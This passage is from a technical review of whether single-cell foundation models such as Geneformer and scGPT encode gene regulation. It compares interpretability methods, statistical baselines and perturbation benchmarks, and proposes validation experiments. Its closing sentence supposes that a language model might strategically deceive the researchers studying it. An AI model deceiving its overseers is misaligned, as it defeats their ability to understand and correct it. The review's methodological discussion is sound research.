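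The transcoders are a fairly rough imitation of the feed-forward blocks. Replacing the blocks with transcoders raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the blocks raised it to 12.67. The features were also hard to interpret. Hosokawa and colleagues examined 20 at random and could link only seven to specific genes or gene families. Cell2Sentence splits gene names into pieces of text, so some features respond to fragments such as the "2" at the end of many gene names.

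In Hosokawa and colleagues' main example, the model correctly identified a heart cell as an endothelial cell, the type that lines blood vessels. Tracing back from that answer led to features for VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, genes closely associated with endothelial cells. These features plausibly explain how the model recognised the cell, but a model can use VWF as a marker of endothelial cells without encoding what regulates that gene. The training data also included abstracts of biology papers, so the model may have learned the association from text. Hosokawa and colleagues did not compare the circuit with any perturbation data.

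### Causes in the model and causes in the cell

One of the main examples in the preprint on circuit tracing starts from F3717, a feature in Geneformer's first layer that Kendiukhov labels "DNA repair". Removing it lowers the activation of a "kinetochore" feature in layer 6 (*d* = −3.47). Kinetochores attach chromosomes to the fibres that pull them apart when a cell divides. Kendiukhov relates this effect to a known process in which damaged DNA activates a checkpoint that stops cell division.

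The experiment shows causation inside Geneformer, because Kendiukhov kept the input the same, removed one feature and observed a change in another. But the experiment did not damage or repair any cell's DNA, or change any gene's expression. To show the corresponding effect in cells, an experimenter would have to damage DNA or silence repair genes and then measure the kinetochore genes.

Co-expression is a simpler explanation for the link. In the atlas, Kendiukhov describes F3717 as a cell-division feature, with CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK among its top genes. Dividing cells express these genes together with kinetochore genes, so Geneformer could use one group to help predict the other. With this label, the link no longer suggests anything about DNA damage.

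The order of the two features is not evidence of a biological sequence either. Removing a feature can affect only later layers, so every traced link must run from an earlier layer to a later one. The preprint nevertheless cites 300 links from DNA-damage features to cell-cycle features, all running forwards, as confirmation that the model's layers follow the order of events in a cell.

A link between two features can even have the opposite sign to the regulation in a cell. The published version highlights a link from a "DNA damage response" feature to one for the "G2/M transition", the step at which a cell starts to divide. Removing the first feature lowers the second, so the damage feature promotes the division feature in the model, whereas DNA damage blocks this step in a cell. The link is more consistent with genes whose expression rises together in dividing cells than with a checkpoint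 that stops division.

The exhaustive study has a similar problem with its result on cell maturity. Kendiukhov increased the activity of three features in Geneformer's last layer and reports that this pushed immature immune cells towards maturity. The intervention changed only the model's output, and by a tiny amount. Kendiukhov chose these features because they are more active in mature cells, and the last layer feeds directly into the output, so a shift towards genes typical of mature cells is not surprising.

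*From Observation to Insight* (2026) uses single-cell models to illustrate this general limit, and describes interpretability research as "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Better tracing would not remove the limit, because two different gene networks can generate identical data, as in the three-gene example. Training on either could then produce exactly the same model, with the same features and links between them. To find out which network the cells have, researchers would need to perturb the cells themselves.

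## Whether the models add anything to simple statistics

Even an accurate network extracted from a foundation model adds nothing if simple statistics on the same expression table would produce the same network. Comparisons so far have given mixed results. Combining similarities between scGPT's or Geneformer's internal vectors with GENIE3-style scores improved on the predictions from those scores alone. scPRINT beat GENIE3 on Omnipath, but not on the K562 screen with its default settings. In brain cells, Kendiukhov found that attention, correlation, mutual information, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 (a tree-based method similar to GENIE3) performed almost identically on curated links, with AUROCs between 0.518 and 0.526.

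### TranscriptFormer's TF-gene associations

TranscriptFormer is a generative model that builds up a cell gene by gene, assigning a probability to every possible next gene. The preprint that introduced it, *A Cross-Species Generative Cell Atlas Across 1.5 Billion Years of Evolution*, reports that users can prompt the model to predict interactions between genes. *TranscriptFormer*, an account from Biohub, the organisation behind the model, describes the result more modestly, as finding which genes are co-expressed in a given cell type.

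To find genes associated with a TF, researchers compare the probability of gene *g* when the prompt contains the TF *t* with its probability when the prompt does not. The score is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(*g*, *t*) = log [P(*g* | *t*) / P(*g*)]

If the probability of KLF1 is 0.001 by default and 0.004 after GATA1, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39.

*Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, February 2026) computes the same score from normalised expression data, without a model. Here P(*g*) is the share of all cells that express the gene, and P(*g* | *t*) is the share among cells where the TF is highly expressed. The associated genes overlapped with the TFs' partners in STRING far more than chance would predict, but the February version of the paper did not run the same test on TranscriptFormer.

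The November revision did. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) applied the same significance test and STRING check to both methods for five transcription factors.

| | Expression data alone | TranscriptFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant associations | 434 | 357 |
| Share supported by STRING | 63% | 63% |
| Share among each TF's top 25 genes | 75% | 62% |
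| Share among each TF's top 50 genes | 70% | 58% |
| Share among each TF's top 100 genes | 56% | 50% |

Random genes would score below 2%, so both methods do better than chance, and the model shows no advantage. It is less clear whether the simple method is better. For that method, Souza and Mehta used bone marrow cells and chose thresholds separately for each TF to get as many significant genes as possible. The TranscriptFormer prompt specified the sequencing method but not the tissue. Four of the five TFs (E2F8, FOXM1, MYBL2 and PTTG1) are typical of dividing cells, so the test mostly measures how well each method finds cell-division genes. The comparison is also only between success rates, which could be equal even if the two lists had few genes in common.

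Souza and Mehta conclude that regulatory structure is already present in co-expression patterns. That goes too far, because PMI can be rewritten as

log [P(*g* and *t*) / (P(*g*) P(*t*))]

which stays the same when *g* and *t* swap places. The score computed from cells therefore measures co-occurrence and has no direction. STRING's main network has no direction either. Souza and Mehta also call STRING independent of the single-cell data, but they used the combined score from version 12.5, which includes co-expression evidence from CELLxGENE, one of the sources of TranscriptFormer's training data.

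A generative model ought to reproduce the co-occurrence of genes in its training cells, so it is unsurprising that the model ties with the simple statistic on well-sampled tissue. The model would be more useful for tissues with few or no measured cells, where nobody can compute the statistic directly. Biohub suggests that a prompted model can make predictions beyond the atlas data. One could test this by withholding a tissue from training and comparing the model's associations for that tissue with those from related tissues.

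### Linear baselines for real perturbations

Predicting the effect of a real perturbation is a harder test, because co-expression alone is often misleading. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compares seven deep networks with very simple rules. Five of the networks are foundation models, including scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation.

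Their first test used K562 cells in which experimenters had switched on 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline uses only the single-gene results:

prediction for A and B = expression with A + expression with B − expression in control cells

If activating A raises a gene by 1.0 on the log scale and activating B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by 1.5. Every model had a substantially larger error than the baseline.

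The additive rule can't predict interactions, where the joint effect of perturbing two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. There were 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the models predicted them better than a rule that always predicts no change, as if the two effects cancelled out. For most genes, scGPT's predictions did not vary with the perturbation.

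The second test covered knockdowns of genes absent from the perturbation training data, in K562 and RPE1 cells. No deep model consistently beat the average response to the training knockdowns, which is the same prediction whichever gene is knocked down. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that scGPT's developers reported better results partly because the linear baseline they used seems to have defaulted to predicting no change for any new perturbation.

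### Benchmarks that favour the models, and some that don't

Later work has complicated this result but not overturned it. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as scGPT and two other deep models across ten datasets. In a 2026 review, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues report that foundation models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and conclude that "the jury is still out".

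The results that *CisTransCell* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists for earlier methods clearly depend on the dataset and measure. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured responses, first over all genes and then over genes whose expression changed.

| Method | Gene activation, K562 | Knockdown, K562 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of known perturbations | 0.40 / 0.59 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
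| Linear model | 0.38 / 0.56 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| scFoundation | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.25 / 0.47 |
| scGPT | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.43 |

The foundation models do much better on the activation data, but the comparison omits the additive baseline, which had beaten them on the same data. On the knockdown data, the average does better across all genes, and scFoundation does barely better across the genes that changed.

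scGPT may also help with drugs. Maleki, Huetter and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning of Single-Cell Foundation Models Enables Zero-Shot Molecular Perturbation Prediction*, kept scGPT frozen and trained small added layers, with less than 1% as many parameters, to take in a drug's structure. They report large improvements over existing methods in cell lines absent from training. This is a point in favour of pretraining, though a frozen scGPT with random weights would be the best control.

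The newest results mostly favour simple methods. *Predicting transcriptional interactions with GrnPFN* (2026) reports good predictions of non-additive effects, which earlier models missed. For the eight strongest interactions involving three related TFs in K562 cells, the cosine similarity between prediction and measurement was 0.65 to 0.94. GrnPFN and kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, beat the deep networks in the comparison by similar margins.

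Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, studied a different task: predicting a knockdown's effect in one cell line from its measured effects in others. Their linear model, BiPert, writes the effect of knockdown *p* in cell line *l* as

effect(*p*, *l*) ≈ V(*l*) U(*p*)

where U(*p*) is a short list of numbers that describes the knockdown in every line, and V(*l*) converts it into gene-expression changes in that line. Across four cell lines, BiPert's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the measured effects, better than State, a transformer trained on perturbation data. TabICL, a general model for tables that also received outside information about the genes, was slightly ahead at 0.48.

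Sharma and Zelezniak also reversed the task, identifying the silenced gene from the cells. When the training data included the same donor under another condition, a deep network, ExPert, put the right gene in its top ten 75% of the time, against 44% for the linear method. In new cell lines, the linear method did better, at 54% to 43%. Deep networks may therefore be worth using when the new cells closely resemble the training cells.

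### What poor predictions say about internal knowledge

A model can encode a TF's direct targets and still do badly on these benchmarks. Suppose a knockdown changes 50 genes by 0.3 each as part of a general stress response, and five direct targets by 0.5 each. Error is usually calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and measured expression.

| Prediction | Error |
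|---|---|
| No change | √5.75 = 2.40 |
| The five direct targets exactly, nothing else | √4.50 = 2.12 |
| The general stress response exactly, no direct targets | √1.25 = 1.12 |

The average over other knockdowns captures the stress response, so it would easily beat a model that correctly identified every direct target but captured nothing else. Good prediction doesn't prove that a model represents a regulatory network either, because the additive baseline does very well without representing any regulatory links.

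Training by masked prediction is another reason the models can fail. Even an ideal predictor identifies the right neighbours but misses indirect effects when only one input changes, as in the earlier three-gene chain.

Researchers can partly get around a bad output by taking the model's internal vectors and training a new predictor on them. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did this with a linear model:

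Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the measured expression, with a row for each gene and a column for each perturbation. G describes the genes, P describes the perturbations, W is the fitted link between them, and b is each gene's average. With G from scGPT, the linear model did at least as well as scGPT's own output and beat the average, so scGPT's vectors contain some useful information. But they did not consistently beat a G computed from the perturbation training data by principal component analysis, and their benefit over random vectors was small.

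This is moderate evidence that scGPT's gene vectors don't contain detailed information about gene regulation, at least in a form that a linear model can use. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the model, because these vectors are the same in every cell.

### Training on perturbed cells

One method consistently beat all the others in that study, and it also used pretraining, but on perturbation data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took P from knockdowns in one cell line and used it to predict knockdowns in another. Models such as State and the one in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* apply the same idea on a larger scale.

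Perturbation data show the direction of a link and can also help separate direct effects from indirect ones. In the three-gene chain, lowering A by one unit lowers C by 0.64, the amount the route through B would produce (0.8 × 0.8), so A probably has no direct effect on C. If C had fallen by 0.9, a direct link or an unmeasured route would have to explain the other 0.26. The calculation assumes linear effects and no feedback, and it requires perturbing B as well as A.

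A model trained on perturbation data could learn these relations, but the tests so far are fairly discouraging. In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' more realistic simulation, scores from perturbation-trained models could not identify direct targets, and Alwani and Wang found that predicted responses made networks harder to recover.

A model trained on perturbations also has to improve on its own training data. A knockdown screen already shows which genes respond, so the model adds something only for genes or cell types outside the screen. Sharma and Zelezniak found that State reproduced the effects for knockdowns and cell lines it had trained on but not for new ones. Under the same scoring, the measured effects in the training data identified more silenced genes than State's predictions did.

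The data may be too weak for many TFs. In a screen that switched on 1,833 TFs in fibroblasts and RPE1 cells, Sharma and Zelezniak tested whether a TF's effect measured with one set of guide molecules could identify the same TF, ranking it first among all 1,833, when measured with another set. For 1,720 TFs, it failed in both cell types. This is a demanding test, but a model is unlikely to learn a TF's targets from effects this hard to reproduce.

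### Building known networks into the model

Some developers instead give the model a regulatory network to start with. GeneCompass includes known regulatory links in its input. Biohub's *Teaching AI To Think Like A Cell* explains that GREmLN uses such links to focus attention on gene pairs that the network makes plausible. A mathematical approximation lets influence spread along longer paths. Biohub reports that GREmLN outperformed Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation on several tasks with a third to a tenth of their training cells and parameters.

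This may well be a good way to make a model more efficient, but finding the supplied links in its attention weights afterwards is not a discovery. Suppose a mask blocks attention between most gene pairs and allows 60% of the links in a reference database but only 4% of the unlisted pairs. Give the allowed pairs random weights and the blocked pairs zero. A true link then beats a false one outright in 0.60 × 0.96 = 57.6% of comparisons. In another 0.60 × 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.96 = 40.8%, both pairs are allowed or both are blocked, and the true link wins half the time on average:

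AUROC = 0.576 + 0.408 / 2 = 0.78

The model has learned nothing from any cell, yet it outscores Geneformer's best attention layer on TRRUST.

Testing against a different database does not necessarily help, because some databases, such as CollecTRI and TRRUST, share entries. A strict mask also rules out real discoveries, because a link missing from the supplied network can never receive attention.

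Biohub highlights GREmLN's predictions of gene relationships in immune cells that have entered tumours. These predictions would be evidence that the model had learned the relationships if the network supplied for those cells left them out. Researchers could test this directly by removing some links before training, along with any copies from other databases, and checking whether the model ranks them above unlisted pairs. Training a second copy of the model with a rewired network that keeps each gene's number of links would show how much of the success comes from degree bias.

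DNA sequence is a less circular kind of prior knowledge. Zhang and colleagues give their model, CisTransCell, one vector computed from the DNA around the start of each gene, where many TFs bind, and another from the gene's RNA sequence. These vectors contain evidence about regulation that expression tables lack, without listing which TF controls which gene. But the model can also use them just to tell genes apart, so any network from such a model would still need to be compared with one from a model trained on shuffled sequence vectors.

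## What a successful recovery would show

A researcher who reports that a model has learned gene regulation could be making any of six claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What a pass could still mean |
|---|---|---|
| The model's scores or vectors correlate with known links | A better match with the reference network than with rewired copies that keep each gene's number of links | The model groups co-expressed genes |
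| They add to simple features | Better predictions than expression level, variance and correlation give alone | A classifier recognises familiar genes |
| They work for pairs of unseen genes | Pairs in which neither gene appeared in the classifier's training data | The model represents which genes work together, but not which regulates which |
| They give direction and sign in the right cell type | Pairs of TFs in which only one regulates the other, and links that exist in one cell type but not another | The information plays no part in the model's predictions |
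| The model uses the information | Altering it inside the model changes predictions for the TF's targets more than for similar genes | The model relies on a link that cells do not have |
| The model reveals new links | Experiments on pairs that researchers fixed in advance | A simple statistic would have found the same links |

The evidence for the first two claims is fairly good when the reference is a curated database, but not when it is a knockdown screen. There is almost no evidence for pairs of unseen genes. No method has clearly recovered the direction of specific links from a model trained only on unperturbed cells.

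The claim about use differs from the others because it is about the model rather than the cell. An experiment could confirm a regulatory link in the cell even if that link has no effect on Geneformer's predictions.

### Laboratory confirmations so far

No laboratory appears to have confirmed a new regulatory link read from the internals of a single-cell foundation model. Qi and colleagues describe the links their method predicts as hypotheses that need experimental testing before any clinical use. The successes developers report concern either the role of a single gene or links biologists already knew.

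In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, a developer of Geneformer mentions the discovery of a new TF in heart muscle cells and of candidate treatment targets for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Experiments in cells supported both findings, but such experiments can show that a gene matters to heart muscle cells without showing which genes it controls. *Multimodal foundation model predicts zero-shot functional perturbations and cell fate dynamics* reports that PertFormer, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on nine types of molecular data, identified new treatment targets for tumours. Experiments supported these targets too, but identifying a treatment target also doesn't establish which genes it regulates.

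*Predictive single cell foundation model for gene regulation and aging* tests Tabula on links between genes rather than single genes, and reports that simulated perturbations recovered 24 of 29 known interactions. A pair apparently counts as recovered if either of two scores gets it right. If "right" means telling activation from repression, two independent random guesses per pair would recover three quarters of the pairs on average, or about 22 of the 29.

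*Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) comes closest to a confirmed link. Its model takes DNA sequence and a cell's RNA as input and learns from real perturbations to predict changes in gene expression. The developer left the perturbation of GFI1B, a TF in blood development, out of the training data, then read GFI1B's likely targets from the attention weights. Targets known from existing experiments were 6.6 times as common among these genes as expected by chance.

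The training data did not include the GFI1B perturbation, so the model could not repeat the measured response. But this result covers only one TF, and the experiments were done before the prediction. The training data also included responses to other perturbations, and the genes that respond to most of them may include many of GFI1B's targets.

### A prospective test

A stronger test would fix the predictions before anyone runs the experiments. It could work as follows:

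1. Grow red-cell precursors from human stem cells, and choose ten TFs that these cells express but whose targets nobody has mapped in them.
2. For each TF, take the 20 genes that the model ranks highest among those no database lists as its targets, and record whether the model predicts activation or repression. This gives 200 predicted pairs.
3. Match each predicted gene with a control gene that the model ranks much lower for the same TF. The two should have similar expression, variance, numbers of recorded links and correlation with the TF. Give each control pair the same predicted sign as its match.
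4. Publish both lists and the planned analysis.
5. Map where each TF binds in these cells, and count a gene as bound if there is a site within 10,000 DNA letters of its start.
6. Edit the cells so that a drug destroys the TF's protein within hours. Measure RNA soon afterwards, before most indirect effects appear.

A pair is confirmed if the TF binds near the gene and the gene's expression changes in the predicted direction. Binding alone would be too lenient a test, because more than half of the possible pairs count as bound in BEELINE's mouse blood data.

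The model passes if confirmed predictions outnumber confirmed controls by at least two to one overall, and also outnumber them for at least eight of the ten TFs. The second condition prevents one TF with unusually many targets from producing the whole result.

Suppose the experiments confirm about 10 control pairs (5%) and about 40 predicted pairs (20%). If the pairs vary independently, the model would pass about nine times in ten. If the true rate were 5% for both lists, it would pass less than once in 200 attempts.

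The cost depends mainly on the number of TFs, because both experiments cover nearly all genes at once. Researchers could therefore add a third list at almost no extra cost, containing the 200 new pairs that a simple method such as GENIE3 ranks highest. If that list did as well as the model's, the model would contain real regulatory information but would not be needed to find it. Repeating the experiments in a second cell type with the same TFs would show whether the predictions change when the regulatory links do.

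A failure would be harder to interpret, because buffering and distant binding sites would hide some real links in both lists, so a model with a little information about regulation could miss the threshold.

### Biology as a testing ground for interpretability

Kendiukhov argues that experiments like these can also test interpretability methods. When researchers find an apparent circuit in a language model, they often have nothing outside the model to check it against. But if they conclude that a feature in Geneformer represents the targets of GATA1, they can test that claim by knocking down GATA1. Single-cell models are also small enough to study in great detail, yet they are real research tools. Kendiukhov also considers improving these models less risky than improving general-purpose AI.

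Research on protein language models offers some precedent. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite studies in which interventions on these models revealed which parts of a protein touch in three dimensions, although the models had trained only on sequences. Such results are much easier to check than gene networks, because measured protein structures show which parts touch and which do not. For single-cell models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues are less optimistic than Kendiukhov and write that scarce biological ground truth limits interpretability research.

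Their own results suggest that the approach works better for cell types, where biologists know many marker genes. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to find which genes drove a model's classification of blood cells into 22 subtypes. These genes matched the known markers better when the classification was correct than when it was wrong.

### What experiments cannot check

The main objection to Kendiukhov's argument is that experiments describe the cell, whereas an interpretability method is meant to describe the model. The two can come apart:

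| Link exists in the cell | Model represents it | Method reports it | Result against experiments | Correct about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | correct | yes |
| yes | no | yes | correct | no |
| yes | no | no | missed link | yes |
| no | yes | yes | false link | yes |

The method loses points in the last two rows for describing the model accurately, and it gains a point in the second row for a link the model does not contain.

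*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tested several attribution methods, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs, on a small neural network trained to predict how far simulated cells had developed. The cells developed under a known gene network, and the test scored each method by how highly it ranked the transcription factors (TFs) driving the simulation. The paper's own method beat two standard ones for every transition between cell states. But the neural network could have made its predictions from the TFs' target genes, which also change as cells develop. In that case, a method that ranked the TFs highly would correctly identify what drove the simulated cells but misidentify what the neural network used to make its predictions.

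Some checks on a method require no biological knowledge. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues altered a cell's genes one after another, starting with those a method ranked most important, and recorded how quickly the model's support for its predicted cell type fell. They then repeated the test in reverse order. The score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, so a higher score means the method better identified the genes the model relied on.

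| Method | Cell2Sentence, 410M parameters | Cell2Sentence, 2B parameters | scGPT, blood version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation (better of two versions) | 1.28 | 1.09 | 5.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Attention weights combined across layers | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Attention weights were no better than a random order for either Cell2Sentence model, and for scGPT they were far worse than relevance propagation. Integrated gradients worked well for one model and failed badly for another, so a method that works for one model may not work for the next. The test covers cell types rather than gene regulation, but researchers could apply it to predictions of a TF's targets.

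### Simulated cells with a known network

A method may fail to recover a gene network because the method is weak, the model never learned the links, or the reference is poor. Kendiukhov accepts that the existing results cannot distinguish between the first two explanations. Either could explain why Geneformer and scGPT yield similarly poor networks despite their different designs.

Researchers could separate the three by training models on simulated cells whose gene network they wrote. To test the method, they could train a model on enough perturbed cells that it predicts new perturbations almost perfectly. That model must contain information about the network in some form, so if the method finds nothing, the method has failed.

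To test for false discoveries, researchers could train one model on unperturbed cells from the chain A → B → C and another on unperturbed cells from A ← B → C, with the same correlations in both datasets. Neither model can learn which network produced its training data. If a method reports the chain for both models, it is right about the first only by accident.

To measure the effect of a poor reference, they could delete links from the answer key until it is as sparse and uneven as TRRUST, then score the same method again. The drop in score would show how much of a low score in real cells could be due to the reference alone.

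The study by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues comes closest to this programme. In their simulator, expression changes over time according to

d**x** = (R**x** + **b** + **γ**) d*t* + σ d**w**

Here **x** holds the expression of every gene, R the regulatory links, **b** the baseline and **γ** the perturbation, while the last term adds random noise. The simulator supplies two answer keys. R**γ** gives a perturbation's direct effects on other genes, and −R⁻¹**γ** gives its total effects once the cell has settled. For the chain A → B → C from earlier, lowering A by one unit has these effects:

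| | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.8 | 0 |
| Total | −0.8 | −0.64 |

A knockdown screen measures only something close to the total effects. The equations also show why a good probe could fail on a model that predicts perfectly. The model could store the table of total effects instead of the direct links. Inverting that table recovers every direct link, but a probe that looks for direct links one pair of genes at a time might find none.

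Rezaei Jafari and colleagues first tested how well the network could be recovered from the simulated data alone, by comparing expression in perturbed and unperturbed cells. The differences in expression matched the true links much better than anything they extracted from the model. Since the reference network was complete and the data contained the information, the shortfall had to come from either the model or the extraction method.

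The model was probably a larger problem than the method. Across all genes, its predictions had an error of 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a rule that always predicts the average perturbed cell. Tracing the model's predictions back to the input that specifies the perturbation gave a result that matched the network about as well as the predictions did, so the method seems to have captured most of the information about the network that the model could provide.

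In another comparison, hiding a gene from the model, which resembles a simulated knockout, recovered that gene's direct targets little better than expected from rewired networks. Relevance propagation, applied to the same gene in the same model, gave a modest but statistically significant result. The model evidently contained some information about direct links that hiding the gene largely missed.

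Information can also be present inside a model before its predictions reflect it. A quarter of the way through training on perturbed cells, relevance scores recovered known targets better than in untrained models, but the model's predictions did not. Poor predictions therefore may not mean that a model lacks the information. But this result comes from the test on the six most responsive genes, in which no score beat the rewired networks, so the early signal may reflect only which genes respond strongly.

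The simulated network was also much simpler than a real one. Every gene had exactly ten regulators, drawn at random from all the other genes. In real cells, only some genes are TFs and a few of those have very many targets, so degree bias would be a bigger problem. What a model learns from pretraining on unperturbed cells alone remains untested, since this model had also trained on perturbed cells and Kendiukhov's planted networks involved no trained model.

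### What would carry over to language models

Kendiukhov argues that the checks developed for single-cell models are useful for language models too. The checks include comparing a method with trivial baselines, measuring what it adds beyond them, and confirming that an ablation changed the model's internal activity before concluding that the removed part doesn't matter. The preprint on attention presents them more cautiously, as a reusable standard for single-cell models.

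Kendiukhov also argues that ablating components one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose two attention heads do the same job and either is enough. Removing one lowers the model's performance by 0, and removing both lowers it by 10, so both heads would look useless in a ranking based on single removals. Shapley values avoid this by averaging a head's effect over every order of removal. Each head has an effect of 0 when removed first and 10 when removed second, so each gets a value of 5. Kendiukhov found large interactions between components in single-cell models. The mathematics applies to any transformer, but Kendiukhov has not measured how large the problem is in language models.

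The biological findings carry over much less to other models. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* says its conclusions should hold for similar transformers but leaves other single-cell models to future work. If SAEs find little regulation in Geneformer because Geneformer never learned it, that result is not evidence against using SAEs in language models. A success would be more informative because it would show that a method can recover real structure nobody had labelled for the model.

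A single-cell model is not a system that might strategically deceive the people who study it, and Kendiukhov counts this as an advantage. But it also means that even a successful recovery would not show that the method works on a language model that might deceive them.
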